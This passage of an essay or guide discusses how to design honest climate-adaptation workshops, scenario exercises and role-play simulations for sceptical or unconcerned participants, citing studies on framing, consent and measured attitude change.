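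After sharing their memories, participants looked at a graph of Wyoming's temperature and precipitation from 1921 to 2021 and discussed how drought had affected them. They then watched an animated map that showed the state warming decade by decade until 2090. Finally, they worked through two scenarios, one warmer and drier ("Parched") and one warmer and wetter ("Damp"). The facilitators gave few details so that participants could fill in the effects from their own experience. The facilitators never referred directly to climate change, but both scenarios openly assumed warming and left only rain and snow uncertain.

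Participants talked about lost crops, high meat prices and how close wildfires had come to their homes. Worry was the most common emotion in the transcripts, followed by a mixture that included sadness, hope and enthusiasm. People proposed managing water more carefully and limiting its use in homes and on farms. In all three towns, someone said something like they had always got through droughts and always would. The Parched scenario felt familiar, but at least one participant found the implications of a wetter future very hard to imagine. Some participants were openly sceptical about the science or the causes of warming, and many stayed to talk after the session.

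Of the 27 participants, 21 completed a survey afterwards. Two-thirds of respondents said they had learned more about future water scenarios, 86% wanted to help their community understand them, and 91% thought such workshops were effective.

These results are encouraging for a new format, but they don't show that the framing caused them. No group attended the same workshop under the title "climate change", and participants did not answer the same questions beforehand. Keller and colleagues say the workshops built trust and made climate change feel closer, but they acknowledge that the survey had no question about trust, and they never measured whether climate change felt closer than before. Invitations also went disproportionately to people Extension staff already knew. One person declined because the group seemed to have a "climate agenda", and others may have stayed away for the same reason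 without saying so.

The emphasis on the past is also open to question. Keller and colleagues cite a 2016 finding that conservatives respond better to environmental messages about the past than to ones about the future. Stanley, Klas and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism*, tried to replicate it in two large studies and found limited, inconsistent support. In the first, conservatives were more certain that climate change was real after comparing the present with the past. In the second, they were not, and the comparison made liberals less certain. Neither study involved people swapping stories with their neighbours, so the Wyoming method may still work for other reasons. But remembering how a community survived past droughts could also reassure people that they need do nothing new, and the phrase "we always will" hints at that reassurance.

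### Four changes of frame

Experiments can isolate the effect of a frame better than a workshop can, and their results are discouraging. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) combined 76 experiments with about 76,000 participants. Messages meant to increase belief, concern or support for action had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations. This means that a random person who saw a message would score higher than a random person who did not about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect on support for policies was practically zero, at 0.01. Messages meant to sow doubt had a larger effect, of 0.29, so opening a workshop with a debate about whether climate change is real seems unwise.

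Organisers can frame a global issue as a local one. In *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, Nobel and Hiscox (2025) tested this by emailing 12,985 homeowners in wildfire-prone parts of Australia, all customers of one bank, about protecting their property. A random half received a version that named their suburb. Naming the suburb doubled the share who clicked for more information, from 0.48% to 0.96%, or about one extra click for every 200 localised emails. Naming the local area in an invitation is worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but organisers should not expect it to raise attendance much.

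Local consequences can also sound pleasant. In the interviews for *Psychological responses to proximal climate change*, many people liked the idea of warmer summers where they lived, though they saw rising temperatures elsewhere as a problem. Local framing therefore suits water in a dry valley better than temperature in a chilly seaside town.

Most people already think climate change is happening now and nearby, according to a review of 27 opinion polls from around the world described in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). This weakens the case for trying to raise concern by making the issue seem closer, a popular approach based on the theory that people ignore whatever seems remote in time, place or likelihood. The reviewers also found "no consistent evidence" that a sense of distance hinders action, according to Lab Manager. However, *Values interact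 with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* notes that people tend to expect climate change to harm others more than themselves, which fits the Wyoming survey.

The largest test of this frame is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Of 11 interventions, making climate change feel less distant strengthened belief in it the most, but only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Belief rose even among people who began with little, though their support for policies barely increased. Participants who received this intervention also appeared to earn fewer trees for a charity by doing a tedious task, possibly because the intervention had already used up their time. A message designed to induce negative emotions made people more willing to share climate information but seemed to lower sceptics' support for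 policies, which is a good reason to avoid showing a frightening film.

Smaller studies suggest that it is hard to make an issue feel closer to people. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *'Going the distance'*, note that experimental attempts often fail to reduce perceived distance substantially. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues, in *Whose house is on fire*, got inconsistent responses when they described climate change as closer in time or as affecting people more like the audience. A near deadline, such as the bond vote, is probably more useful than the claim that climate change is already here, because the board has to act by the deadline anyway.

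The third change is to discuss a shared hazard instead of its disputed cause. In *Preaching to different choirs*, Hine, Phillips and colleagues (2015) showed people messages about adapting to climate change and asked how much each one motivated them to find out more and respond. Among people dismissive of climate change, messages that left out the term "climate change" and stressed local impacts produced stronger intentions to adapt. This is the most direct support for the Wyoming approach, though the study only measured what people said they would do straight after reading. Specific advice on how to adapt helped with every audience, including people alarmed about climate change, so it is a safer choice for a mixed group.

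Yards and homes on Tangier Island, in Chesapeake Bay, flood regularly, but many residents do not blame climate change, according to Land and Climate Review's *Notes from a disappearing island*. In 2017 the mayor asked President Trump for a sea wall. People who disagree about the cause can evidently want the same wall, but they may still disagree about how high to build it. Someone who expects erosion to continue at its old pace will plan for less water than someone who expects the sea to rise faster. An organiser can postpone the argument about causes, but will often still have to address disagreement over projections of sea level.

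Joint benefits are results that people want whether or not they care about the contested issue, such as lower costs, better health or national security. The evidence that appealing to them persuades anyone is weak. Rode and colleagues combined experiments and estimated an effect of 0.02 for economic messages and 0.06 for security messages, but both estimates are unreliable because each came from so few studies. Stanley and colleagues review several disappointing attempts. A message about the economic harm of an oil spill did not shift environmental attitudes, and a security message left people who doubted climate change angrier and less hopeful. In one study, health messages reduced conservatives' support for climate policy.

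But joint benefits can help a group choose what to do, even if they don't change anyone's beliefs. In the fisheries toolkit, participants look for actions worth taking in every scenario. If fixing leaks saves the valley 2 million cubic metres of water a year, it helps in a drought or if the town merely grows, so a board member who rejects the climate projections can still vote for it.

Nearly all these experiments tested a single message and measured beliefs, intentions or clicks. None measured whether a busy sceptic would accept an invitation or contribute to a workshop. They give good reason not to expect a clever phrase to create concern, but they are only indirect evidence about who will attend.

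### One invitation written three ways

Suppose the state university wants the five members of the valley's county board to attend a half-day exercise. It studies the effects of climate change, it is paying for the exercise, and it hopes that the county will prepare for warming. The first version puts the issue up front:

> *Preparing our county for climate change.* Please join us for a half-day workshop on how climate change will affect the county and how we should respond. University scientists will present the latest projections.

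The invitation is accurate, but it doesn't mention anything the board has to decide. The two members who already worry about climate change will probably come, and the scientists will have plenty of time to explain their work. The other three are likely to expect a lecture followed by a request for support. One of them may also face an opponent at the next election who would use the title against them.

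The second version is about water only:

> *Will the valley have enough water in 2045?* The board votes on the water bond next November. Please join ranchers, builders and the town's water manager for half a day on past droughts and what the valley will need.

This appeals much more to the three doubtful members. It names a decision that belongs to them and people they know, and it suggests that local experience will count. However, it leaves out who is paying and why. If the scientists then show a map of temperatures in 2090, a suspicious member may conclude that the talk of water was bait. The two concerned members might also stay away, because they can't tell that the session will cover the subject they care about.

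The third version keeps the title and first two sentences of the second, then adds:

> We will look at growth, farm prices, leaking pipes and a warmer climate. The university is paying for the session. It studies the effects of climate change and hopes the county will prepare for them. You can take part without accepting its projections or agreeing with anyone about the causes.

This version of the invitation is longer and less catchy, and anyone who refuses to sit through a discussion of warming won't come. But everyone who does come knows what they have agreed to, and the facilitator can turn to climate without embarrassment. A sceptical member can also tell voters that the meeting was about the bond. This is the better version for a public body, because somebody will probably pass the invitation to a reporter, and it should still look honest in the newspaper.

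### When the contested issue disappears

A broader agenda can engage participants so well that they never discuss the subject the convenor wanted to raise. The valley's participants could spend four hours on pipes and house-building without discussing warming. On the figures above, they would then conclude that they had 2 million cubic metres of water to spare in a dry year, when a plan that included warming would have shown a shortage.

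Koslov (2019), in *Avoiding Climate Change*, studied a version of this on Staten Island, New York City's most politically conservative borough, where residents campaigned after Hurricane Sandy for the government to buy their damaged homes. Metropolitics' *Fighting for Retreat after Sandy* reports that more than 2,500 people across New York State had registered interest in a buyout by the end of March 2013, and that nobody may ever redevelop the land the state buys. Such buyouts are among the most drastic forms of adaptation. Koslov uses the term "agnostic adaptation" for action on the effects of climate change that does not acknowledge its existence or human causes. She found that this action and silence about climate change can reinforce each other.

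A common defence of broad agendas is that belief will follow action. Grist quotes a researcher, De Meyer, who says that people usually act first and then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. That may often be true, but the Staten Island case suggests that people can go as far as selling their homes to the state without becoming concerned about climate change. If the organiser's aim was to get people out of danger, their silence about climate change may be acceptable, but if it was to raise concern about the subject, the organiser has failed.

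Organisers can reduce the risk by deciding beforehand what the group must discuss. The Wyoming team made warming part of both scenarios, so nobody could work through either without considering it. The valley's organisers could ask the group to calculate the water balance twice, with and without warming, and reserve the last 40 minutes to discuss what the difference means for the bond. Participants should be free to conclude that the difference has no bearing on the bond.

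### When participants discover a hidden purpose

Framing an exercise around participants' own concerns can backfire if the organizers conceal its wider purpose. For example, a rancher who came to talk about wells might learn during the coffee break that the session is part of a climate communication project. He may then reinterpret everything that came before, including the friendly questions about how the drought of his youth had smelled. Such a discovery will confirm the suspicions of participants who were already distrustful and give those who were only unconcerned a reason for distrust.

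If participants felt tricked, local hosts would suffer most. Keller and colleagues depended on Extension staff whom people already trusted, and those staff would have to keep working with the same ranchers after the researchers returned to their university.

Concealment is also unreliable. The person who declined over a "climate agenda" did so even though the workshops avoided the term. Anyone can look up a funder or a researcher's earlier work in a minute, and suspicious people are the most likely to do it.

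### Whether to leave the term off the invitation

There is a reasonable case for leaving out the term "climate change". In many places it signals a political allegiance, and people who know a great deal about drought may not want to declare one. The term also adds little to reservoir planning, which requires figures on temperature, snow and river flow. The experiment by Hine and colleagues suggests that omitting it can help with dismissive audiences, and in Wyoming sceptics attended and spoke freely.

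However, avoiding a word can strengthen the taboo on it. The Wyoming researchers wanted to show people that their neighbours shared their views on a changing climate, which is harder if nobody may name the subject. Leaving the word out also suggests to concerned residents that the organisers find their vocabulary embarrassing. And tailoring may not be necessary. LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) describes a UK survey experiment whose researchers concluded that campaigns can shift attitudes with broad appeals, without hiding parts of the message from some people. The sample was national, though, and people in rural Wyoming may be harder to persuade.

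Organisers can therefore use their judgement in wording the title, but they should always disclose the purpose. They can reasonably call the session "Water in 2045" as long as they explain their interest in climate in the invitation. They could write "a warmer climate" or "changes in temperature and snowfall", if that describes what participants will discuss. "Future challenges" is too vague, because a reader couldn't tell from it that climate was on the programme.

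Consent is informed only if people know, before they accept, whatever could reasonably change their answer. At a minimum, the invitation or a sheet attached to it should state:

- who is convening the exercise, who is paying, and what each hopes to gain from it
- that the group will discuss the contested issue, and roughly how much of the session it will take up
- whether the organisers hope to change participants' level of concern
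- what they will record or ask in surveys, who will see the answers, and whether they plan to publish
- which decision the results could influence, and who will take it
- that participants may disagree with the scenarios, skip questions or leave

Organisers will most want to drop the third item, because people who know that someone hopes to persuade them may resist, and researchers may fear that participants will adjust their survey answers. A researcher can withhold the exact hypothesis, such as which of two scenarios should have more effect, and explain it at the end. But a person who would have refused to attend an exercise meant to raise concern about climate change has not agreed to one by signing up for a talk about water. Although participants in Wyoming signed a form that permitted recording, people can agree to be recorded without knowing what the organisers hope to achieve.

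## Designing scenarios and roles that do not require agreement

People who accept an honest invitation can still disagree about whether the town will flood. If the session opens with that question, the sceptics must either win the argument or spend the morning working from a premise they reject. A good design gives them something useful to do without requiring the group to settle the question.

### From a disputed claim to a conditional question

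Facilitators usually ask people what they would need if something happened, instead of telling them that it will happen. If an engineer tells a shopkeeper that the sea will flood the high street, she can only agree or disagree. If he asks what she would need by nightfall after finding a metre of water in her shop, she can answer better than anyone else in the room. She might say that she could replace the stock but not the only copy of her accounts. She can say this even if she thinks a flood very unlikely, because describing what would follow from a flood does not commit her to expecting one.

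The device works on the sceptics' claims too. A facilitator who converts only the convenor's claims will seem to be steering the discussion. Here are three claims from the coastal town:

| Claim | Conditional question | What the answers provide |
|---|---|---|
| "The sea will flood the high street within 20 years" (harbour engineer) | If a metre of water stood in the high street one January morning, what would you need by nightfall? | A list of things to store, copy or move now |
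| "The flood maps are exaggerated" (developer) | If the maps proved too gloomy, which spending would we regret, and what could we measure by 2035 to find out? | Work that can wait, and a test that both sides accept |
| "The council has already given up my fields" (farmer) | If the defences ran behind the fields, what would the council owe the owner? If they ran in front, who would pay? | Terms that the council has to work out whichever line it chooses |

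The farmer's question has two halves because the first alone would sound like an attempt to soften him up. The wording of a question can also assume a claim, as "When the sea rises, how will you cope?" assumes that the sea will rise. It is better to describe an event, leave out its cause and accept "nothing" as an answer.

The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council uses conditional questions in a three-hour agenda for groups that already have scenarios. Four small groups each take one scenario and list the biggest problems they would face "if we had to exist in this scenario". They then list new opportunities, and the changes they would make now if they knew this future was coming. The question about opportunities helps sceptics, who often expect such meetings to produce only bad news.

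The agenda ends less well, with a vote on which scenario is most likely. A show of hands would draw attention to the sceptics being in the minority, which hadn't mattered during the morning. If the organiser wants to know what people think, anonymous slips of paper are better.

### Choosing the scenarios

An organiser can build a session around a single crisis or a set of contrasting scenarios. A crisis is quick to explain and gives people something to do straight away, so it suits people who have little time and don't see the issue as urgent. RAND, for example, has used a format with only two turns. But anyone who doubts that the crisis could happen has to suspend that doubt for the whole session, and distrustful participants may wonder why the organiser chose this crisis. A set of contrasting scenarios takes longer, but each participant can usually find something in it close to what they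 expect.

Some experimental evidence supports using a set of scenarios. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson used a business game that players could win only by changing strategy. Players who first imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in new strategies and to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if a player had done very well with the old strategy. This is discouraging for an organiser who wants to reach the shopkeeper, who has done well so far by ignoring the sea.

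The set should include at least one scenario in which the sceptics turn out to be right, because a set made up mostly of warnings reveals what its authors want, as it did at Mont Fleur. In the coastal town, the sea could rise no faster than before, and the town could spend 20 years repaying a loan for defences it never needed. This scenario needs as much detail as the others, a believable cause and somebody who suffers from the wasted money. Otherwise, participants are unlikely to believe that the organiser took it seriously. The sceptics should draft it or at least correct it.

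Sometimes the sceptics' main claim is not plausible, such as a one-metre drop in sea level. Including that scenario out of politeness would annoy everyone else, but the organiser can usually find a weaker version that is plausible. For example, the maps could be right about the harbour but wrong about the developer's site, or the danger could be real but arrive 30 years later than the council expects.

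Participants trust scenarios more if they have written them. Wright and Cairns (2019), in *Does the facilitator of a scenario development activity need substantive knowledge*, describe an exercise on the energy transition in which participants wrote about 250 driving forces on sticky notes. Participants explained each of their notes to the whole group, then grouped the notes into about 10 clusters by looking for causal links. This gives a distrustful person many chances to add something the organiser would have left out. However, explaining 250 notes at one minute each takes more than four hours, and a group of unconcerned people may never write down the issue the organiser wants to discuss.

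For a short session, it makes more sense to supply drafts and let people change them. In the fisheries agenda, each group says what it would add to make the story more memorable and relevant to its own organisation. The organiser should be ready to accept changes that make the convenor look worse, such as residents adding that the council mislaid the pump keys.

### Choosing roles and goals

Participants who play themselves need no briefing, and what they say can go straight into a real plan. This suits exercises that test whether organisations are ready. Playing oneself is harder for people who distrust one another, because an official still has to defend his employer, and his opponents will remember what he conceded.

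Playing an opponent gives people practice in arguing from the other side's interests. It goes wrong if they play the opponent as a fool, especially if real members of that side are present. The best way to prevent this is to provide a role sheet that contains the opponent's strongest argument, preferably in wording that someone on that side has approved.

Fictional roles in a fictional place are the safest for people with something to lose. In *Role-play Simulations for Climate Change Adaptation Education and Engagement*, Rumore, Schenk and Susskind (2016) describe Launton, a storm-battered town that their team invented for residents of Wells, Maine. The Launton simulation was one of four in New England. In another project, 76 people in Rotterdam, Singapore and Boston had to decide whether to revise the plans for an imaginary highway, given serious but uncertain climate risks. In World Climate,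 participants play delegates at UN climate talks.

In their simulations for the New England towns, Rumore and colleagues drew real political tensions from interviews with local people and the risks from climate projections for each town. They say the simulations promote no particular strategy, and players may decide that no action is appropriate. An organiser who copies this approach should combine several interviewees into each character, because people in a small town will otherwise soon work out who said what.

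People can say a fictional place has nothing to do with them, so the organiser has to leave enough time afterwards to compare it with the real one.

Goals can be competitive or shared. Competing for points engages people who expected to be bored, but it also rewards bluffing, which is a poor thing to encourage among people who already distrust each other. A single shared goal avoids this but can hide the conflict that brought the participants together. Giving each player private aims and requiring most players to agree before anything happens, as in a real negotiation, usually works best.

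### A half-day session on Saltby's flood plan

Suppose the coastal town's council invites 30 people to a half-day exercise set in an invented town called Saltby. They sit at five tables of six, and every table has the same six roles. Saltby has 2,000 households, an ageing sea wall and £5 million in savings. It can raise the whole wall for £12 million, build a bank behind the farmer's fields for £7 million, or repair the old wall for £3 million. Each £1 million it borrows over 20 years at 4% adds about £37 a year to every household's bill.

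| Role | Wants | Will not accept | Knows privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council leader | A plan this morning | More than £150 a year on household bills | Her majority depends on one vote |
| Farmer | To keep his fields | Less than £2 million for them | He could rent similar land nearby |
| Shopkeeper | A busy summer | Building work in July or August | A road closure once cost her a third of her takings |
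| Harbour engineer | New defences | Another delay without a date | Inspectors skipped two sections of the wall |
| Ratepayers' chair | Low bills | Spending that relies on the flood maps alone | The last local sea-level forecast was too high |
| Hotel owner | To sell within five years | A plan with no timetable | A buyer has asked to see the flood plan |

The sceptical role is the ratepayers' chair, and he has a good argument. Nobody plays their own job, so the real farmer might play the council leader and the real engineer might argue that the maps are wrong. Anyone who dislikes a role can swap it without explaining why. A plan needs five of the six votes, so no single player can block it, but the group cannot pass a plan that both the farmer and the sceptic oppose.

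| Time | Activity | Information released |
|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | Welcome | Who is paying, who will decide the real plan, and what the note-takers will record |
| 9.15 | Participants read their sheets and privately estimate the chance that a surge will overtop the old wall by 2045 | Map, tide records, costs and role sheets |
| 9.35 | Round one: each table tries to agree on a plan | At 9.55, an insurer announces that it will stop selling policies in the low streets unless Saltby adopts a dated plan within two years |
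| 10.15 | Break | |
| 10.30 | Round two: each table lives with its plan in 2045 | Three tables receive "Quiet Sea" and two receive "The Surge" |
| 11.00 | Round three: the same plan in the other scenario | The remaining scenario |
| 11.30 | Debrief, out of role, then a second private estimate | The results of all three plans in both scenarios |
| 12.20 | A real councillor responds | The date of the council's written reply |
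| 12.30 | Lunch | |

In "Quiet Sea", no water has come over the wall by 2045, and the town is still repaying whatever it borrowed while the school waits for a new roof. In "The Surge", a storm arrives on a high tide in January 2038. If the players chose repairs, 300 homes flood, and the damage is £25 million. The bank or the raised wall would hold, although the bank would leave the fields under water. The insurer's announcement applies in both scenarios, so players who think the maps are wrong still have to deal with an insurer that accepts them.

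Players who talk frankly enough can find a deal that satisfies nearly everyone at the table. Building the bank and paying the farmer £2 million would cost £9 million in total. The town would have to borrow £4 million, adding about £147 to each bill, which is just within the leader's limit. The sceptic might still refuse, or might agree if the council first sets out which tide readings would justify the work.

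The debrief is where participants bring the game back to their own town, so the facilitator should end the last round on time even if a table is about to agree. People take off their role badges, give their own names and then discuss questions such as these:

- What did your table decide, and who gave up the most?
- Which of your character's arguments was better than you expected?
- In "Quiet Sea", what did you regret paying for?
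- What was worth doing in both scenarios?
- What would you have to see in the next five years to change your mind about the sea?
- How does our town differ from Saltby, including its insurance and house prices?
- What should the council find out before it votes?

The figures also give people a better way to argue about likelihood. If *p* is the chance of the surge by 2045, repairs have an expected cost of 3 + 25*p* million pounds, compared with 7 million for the bank. The bank is therefore cheaper if *p* is above 4 ÷ 25, or 16%. If the farmer receives £2 million, the threshold rises to 24%. This leaves out interest, injuries and much else, but two people who put the chance at 5% and 10% can see that their disagreement doesn't affect this decision. If their estimates are 10% and 40%, the disagreement does affect it, and they know to investigate how likely the surge is.

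### When participants fight the scenario

Some participants refuse to work within a scenario and argue that it could never happen. Organisers call this "fighting the scenario". In Saltby, a player might say that the wall could not fail that way, that someone would have warned the town, or that the exercise is silly.

Some of these objections are correct, and the facilitator should want to hear them. A harbour worker who says that the sluice would drain the high street within an hour has found a mistake in the scenario or a fact that the council didn't know. A useful objection usually names something specific that the organiser could check or change. Someone avoiding the question tends to move from one objection to the next. If the facilitator closes the sluice in the scenario and the player then says that the government would pay for everything, the sluice probably wasn't the real problem.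 A manager who accepts the storm but disputes it as soon as somebody asks about his own pumps may also be protecting himself.

These signs are easy to misread. An expert can raise three good objections in a row, and a frightened person can raise a good one too. The facilitator should assume good faith the first time and try to repair the scenario. The group can make a small change immediately, such as having the sluice jam or limiting the water to half a metre. If the objection is bigger, the facilitator can ask, "What is the worst flood you would find believable?" and let the group use that flood.

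If the objections continue, the facilitator can write the disagreement on a sheet that everyone can see, promise to return to it in the debrief, and repeat the conditional question. Two minutes per objection is usually enough. The facilitator shouldn't defend the scenario's probability, because the group will go back to arguing about a forecast. The facilitator also shouldn't insist that people "just play along" if the scenario contains a real error, because they will stop trusting the other scenarios too. Such errors are much easier to deal with if a knowledgeable sceptic sees the drafts a week earlier.

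A participant who still can't accept any version should be free to say so and do something else, such as recording which assumptions each table relies on. Some people have private reasons for not wanting to imagine a disaster, and the facilitator doesn't need to find out what they are.

### A management team whose exercise failed

Avoidance can also affect a whole group, including people who know they have a problem. Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, analysed a scenario exercise they had run as consultants for a company they called Beta Co. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) later compared that exercise with a successful one and quoted the interviews at length.

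The consultants interviewed all nine senior managers beforehand. Beta Co depended on one main product, which new technology threatened to replace, and its attempts at new business had gone badly. One manager thought the company would be gone in 10 years if it didn't change, and also said, "The board faces a key decision, not us." Another was worried about job security but thought the product had 10 more years of life.

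In the workshops, the managers concluded that in every scenario the new technology would eventually replace their product. They then tried alternative strategies, but none worked in all the scenarios. The company could essentially only carry on as before, and the consultants counted the exercise as a failure.

Hodgkinson and Wright explained this with a theory of decision-making under stress by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. In this theory, people search carefully for a solution if they think they can find one in time. If both changing and not changing look dangerous and they see no better option, they protect themselves by avoiding the decision. They put it off, pass it to somebody else or exaggerate the merits of what they are already doing. The managers had done all three before the exercise began, and the scenarios then made the danger harder to ignore without providing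 a way out. O'Keefe and Wright add in *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions* that the chief executive had a strong need for control and the exercise undermined her belief that she could shape the company's future.

The successful exercise took place at a Scottish whisky bottler. Its managers began with few worries and mainly wanted to bottle 25% more. An outside guest challenged their assumptions, and they realised they were carrying much of their customers' and suppliers' risk. The firm later took over supply-chain management for its whole group. In interviews before the exercise, 13% of the relevant quotations showed signs of avoidance, compared with 33% at Beta Co.

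The relaxed team made good use of its scenarios while the frightened team did not, a slightly surprising result for organisers who treat low concern as the main obstacle. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the firms differed in leadership, power and much else. They also sorted the quotations themselves, so the percentages depend on their judgement.

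In 2006, Richard Whittington, a strategy researcher at Oxford, criticised Hodgkinson and Wright's analysis of Beta Co. In *Completing the Practice Turn in Strategy Research*, he treats strategy as something people do, and wants researchers to consider what happens in a session together with the standard methods and the people who use them. An explanation of what happened at Beta Co would then include the scenario method and how the consultants used it, as well as the managers' state of mind. Hodgkinson and Wright rejected his account as a misinterpretation of their case.

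Whittington's approach raises a fair question, because consultants who explain their own failure have a reason to look for the cause in their clients. In their defence, the interviews came before the workshops, so poor facilitation in the workshops cannot have caused the avoidance seen in the interviews. But this doesn't prove that avoidance caused the failure. Beta Co may have had no good alternative, in which case carrying on was reasonable even though people were unhappy. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*, a later article that Hodgkinson co-wrote, comes closer to Whittington's position by including consultants and facilitators among the factors that researchers should study when these exercises fail.

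O'Keefe and Wright describe another failure, at a maker of electronic engine controls that planned to expand its output from about 20,000 units a year to as many as 100,000. They interviewed six directors and circulated a 22-page report of their anonymous comments. Everyone except the chief executive thought the expansion was very risky. After the directors received the report, the process stalled, key members withdrew, and the chief executive did not change his mind. If one person will make the decision, the organiser should find out before the workshops whether that person is willing to reconsider.

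For a public exercise, the main lesson from Beta Co is to offer people a way to act before showing them the worst. A homeowner in a low-lying street who can't sell her house or afford to raise it may already know the danger. If the council shows her three versions of the flood and nothing she can do, she has good reason to avoid the subject. The council should bring whatever help it can provide, such as a grant or a buyout, and it would be wise to wait if it has none to offer yet.

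### Whether imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Conditional questions let people imagine a flood without believing one will happen, but imagining it may still change what they believe. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major post-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

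Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event as more likely if it comes to mind more easily. Students who also wrote an explanation of how the event could come about were no different from those who only imagined it, which is evidence against the alternative theory that explaining the event convinced people. A scenario with a vivid picture of a flood could therefore raise people's estimates of how likely a flood is, even if nobody presents an argument for it.

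These were students thinking about elections and football, and each imagined a single outcome. Paul Schoemaker, who studied and practised scenario planning, examined the effect of considering several. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), he argued that people are usually too confident in a narrow range of outcomes, and that detailed stories seem more probable than they should. Scenario planners can use the second bias to counter the first. In his experiments, people tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. Wider ranges are not necessarily more accurate, though, and four scenarios that all include a flood would presumably still make a flood seem more likely.

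An organiser who claims only to explore therefore can't promise that participants will leave with the beliefs they arrived with. Suppose a player in Saltby raises her estimate of the chance of the surge from 10% to 20% without seeing any new evidence about the sea. She has crossed the 16% threshold and now prefers the bank to repairs, before any payment to the farmer. Her new estimate may be closer to the truth, but the organiser can't tell that from the exercise. A vivid "Quiet Sea" could also reassure people who ought to be worried.

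The council can reduce the problem by giving both scenarios the same time and detail, and by varying their order between tables, because people may remember the last one best. It should also tell participants that imagining a flood can make one seem more likely, and have them look at the tide records again before they write their second private estimate. It would be more honest for an organiser who spends three hours on disasters and 10 minutes on the alternative to describe the session as an attempt to persuade.

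## Measuring whether reluctant participants changed

An organiser should try to measure whether and how much an exercise changes participants' beliefs, usually by surveying them with the same questions before and after. Two research projects have done this with hundreds of people who played climate role-plays. Both found that participants who began with less concern tended to change more, which is encouraging for organisers who struggle to involve such people. However, questionnaires can produce the same pattern even when an exercise has had no effect.

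### Four towns in New England

The New England Climate Adaptation Project, which invented Launton for the residents of Wells, ran similar role-plays in Dover, Barnstable and Cranston. In total, 555 people took part. Stein describes the Dover version, which took two and a half hours. Participants spent half an hour reading about a city called Northam, an hour negotiating and half an hour discussing what had happened. They had to agree on which climate projections engineers should use for storm drains, how much rainwater developers should manage on their own land, and when any new rules should take effect. About a sixth of the groups failed to agree.

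Participants filled in one questionnaire before the game and another at the end of the workshop, and 510 completed both. Four to six weeks later, the researchers interviewed 140 of them. In her 2015 doctoral thesis on the project, *Role-play simulations*, Rumore reports statistically significant increases in concern about local climate risks, support for local action, and confidence that such action could work. The results were similar in all four towns and across age groups, incomes and political views.

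A statistically significant change is one that chance alone would seldom produce, but it can still be tiny. With 510 pairs of answers, an average change of a tenth of a standard deviation would normally be statistically significant. Dover's figures give a better idea of the size. Among the 115 people who completed both questionnaires there, the share who were "very concerned" about the effects on their town rose from 27% to 39%, an increase of about 14 people. The share who expected climate change to play a significant part in the city's planning over the next decade rose from 13% to 25%. When the researchers asked directly whether the exercise had changed their confidence in the town, 42% said it had gone up and 5% said down.

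The game may not have caused the rise in confidence. Several people told the interviewers they were impressed that Dover had joined the project at all, and one had sat opposite the mayor and half the City Council. A lecture with the same guests might have raised confidence just as much. This suggests that who else attends matters when participants distrust the council.

The project gives fair evidence that mildly concerned people can become more concerned in an evening, but little evidence about unconcerned people like the shopkeeper. According to Rumore and colleagues, awareness and concern rose most among participants who had less of them to begin with. In the thesis, the effect was greatest among people who arrived "somewhat concerned". Both can be true if hardly anyone arrived unconcerned. In Dover, 88% of participants were already at least somewhat concerned, compared with 64% of residents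 in a random poll, which leaves about 14 participants who were less concerned.

The most confident participants became slightly less confident. Rumore and colleagues attribute this to the simulation making them realise how hard adaptation would be, and the participants said the same. That may well be right, but their average confidence would probably have fallen a little even if they had learned nothing.

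### How World Climate works

In World Climate, the simulation of UN climate talks, participants form six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed countries and other developing countries. Each delegation receives a two-page brief. The facilitator, who plays a senior UN official, explains the climate problem and asks the delegations to keep warming by 2100 well below 2°C. Each delegation then decides what its fossil fuel emissions will be for the rest of the century, what it will do to protect or plant forests, and how much money to give to or request from a shared climate fund.

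After the first round, the delegations announce their pledges in short speeches. The facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a simplified climate model that runs on a laptop in about a second, and everyone sees the resulting temperature and sea level. Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018) report in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* that, in their experience, the first pledges always fall short and often lead to about 3.3°C of warming.

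Participants tend to be surprised by this and ask why. Many have agreed to let emissions peak and then fall a little, and expect the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to fall too. The facilitator compares the atmosphere to a bathtub, where the water keeps rising as long as the tap runs faster than the drain, even if someone has turned the tap down slightly. The delegations then negotiate once or twice more before they discuss the experience out of role.

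This design suits sceptics because participants see the consequences of their own decisions, so nobody has to tell them that their plan is inadequate. Anyone who thinks the model overestimates warming can change its assumptions, such as how strongly the temperature responds to carbon dioxide, and run it again. Rooney-Varga and colleagues suspect that people are less likely to resist a frightening result they produced themselves, but did not test this.

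### What the 2018 study found

The study covered 2,042 people in 39 sessions between September 2015 and October 2017. The researchers counted eight countries, though their list of sessions includes nine. Participants ranged from American schoolchildren to academics in Nigeria. Sessions lasted from an hour and a half to three hours.

The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1. They combined six questions about worry, fear, guilt, anger, alarm and personal importance into a measure of urgency, and four questions about what people were likely to do into a measure of intent.

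| Measure | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who knew that humans are the main cause | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge of impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Share who understood how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
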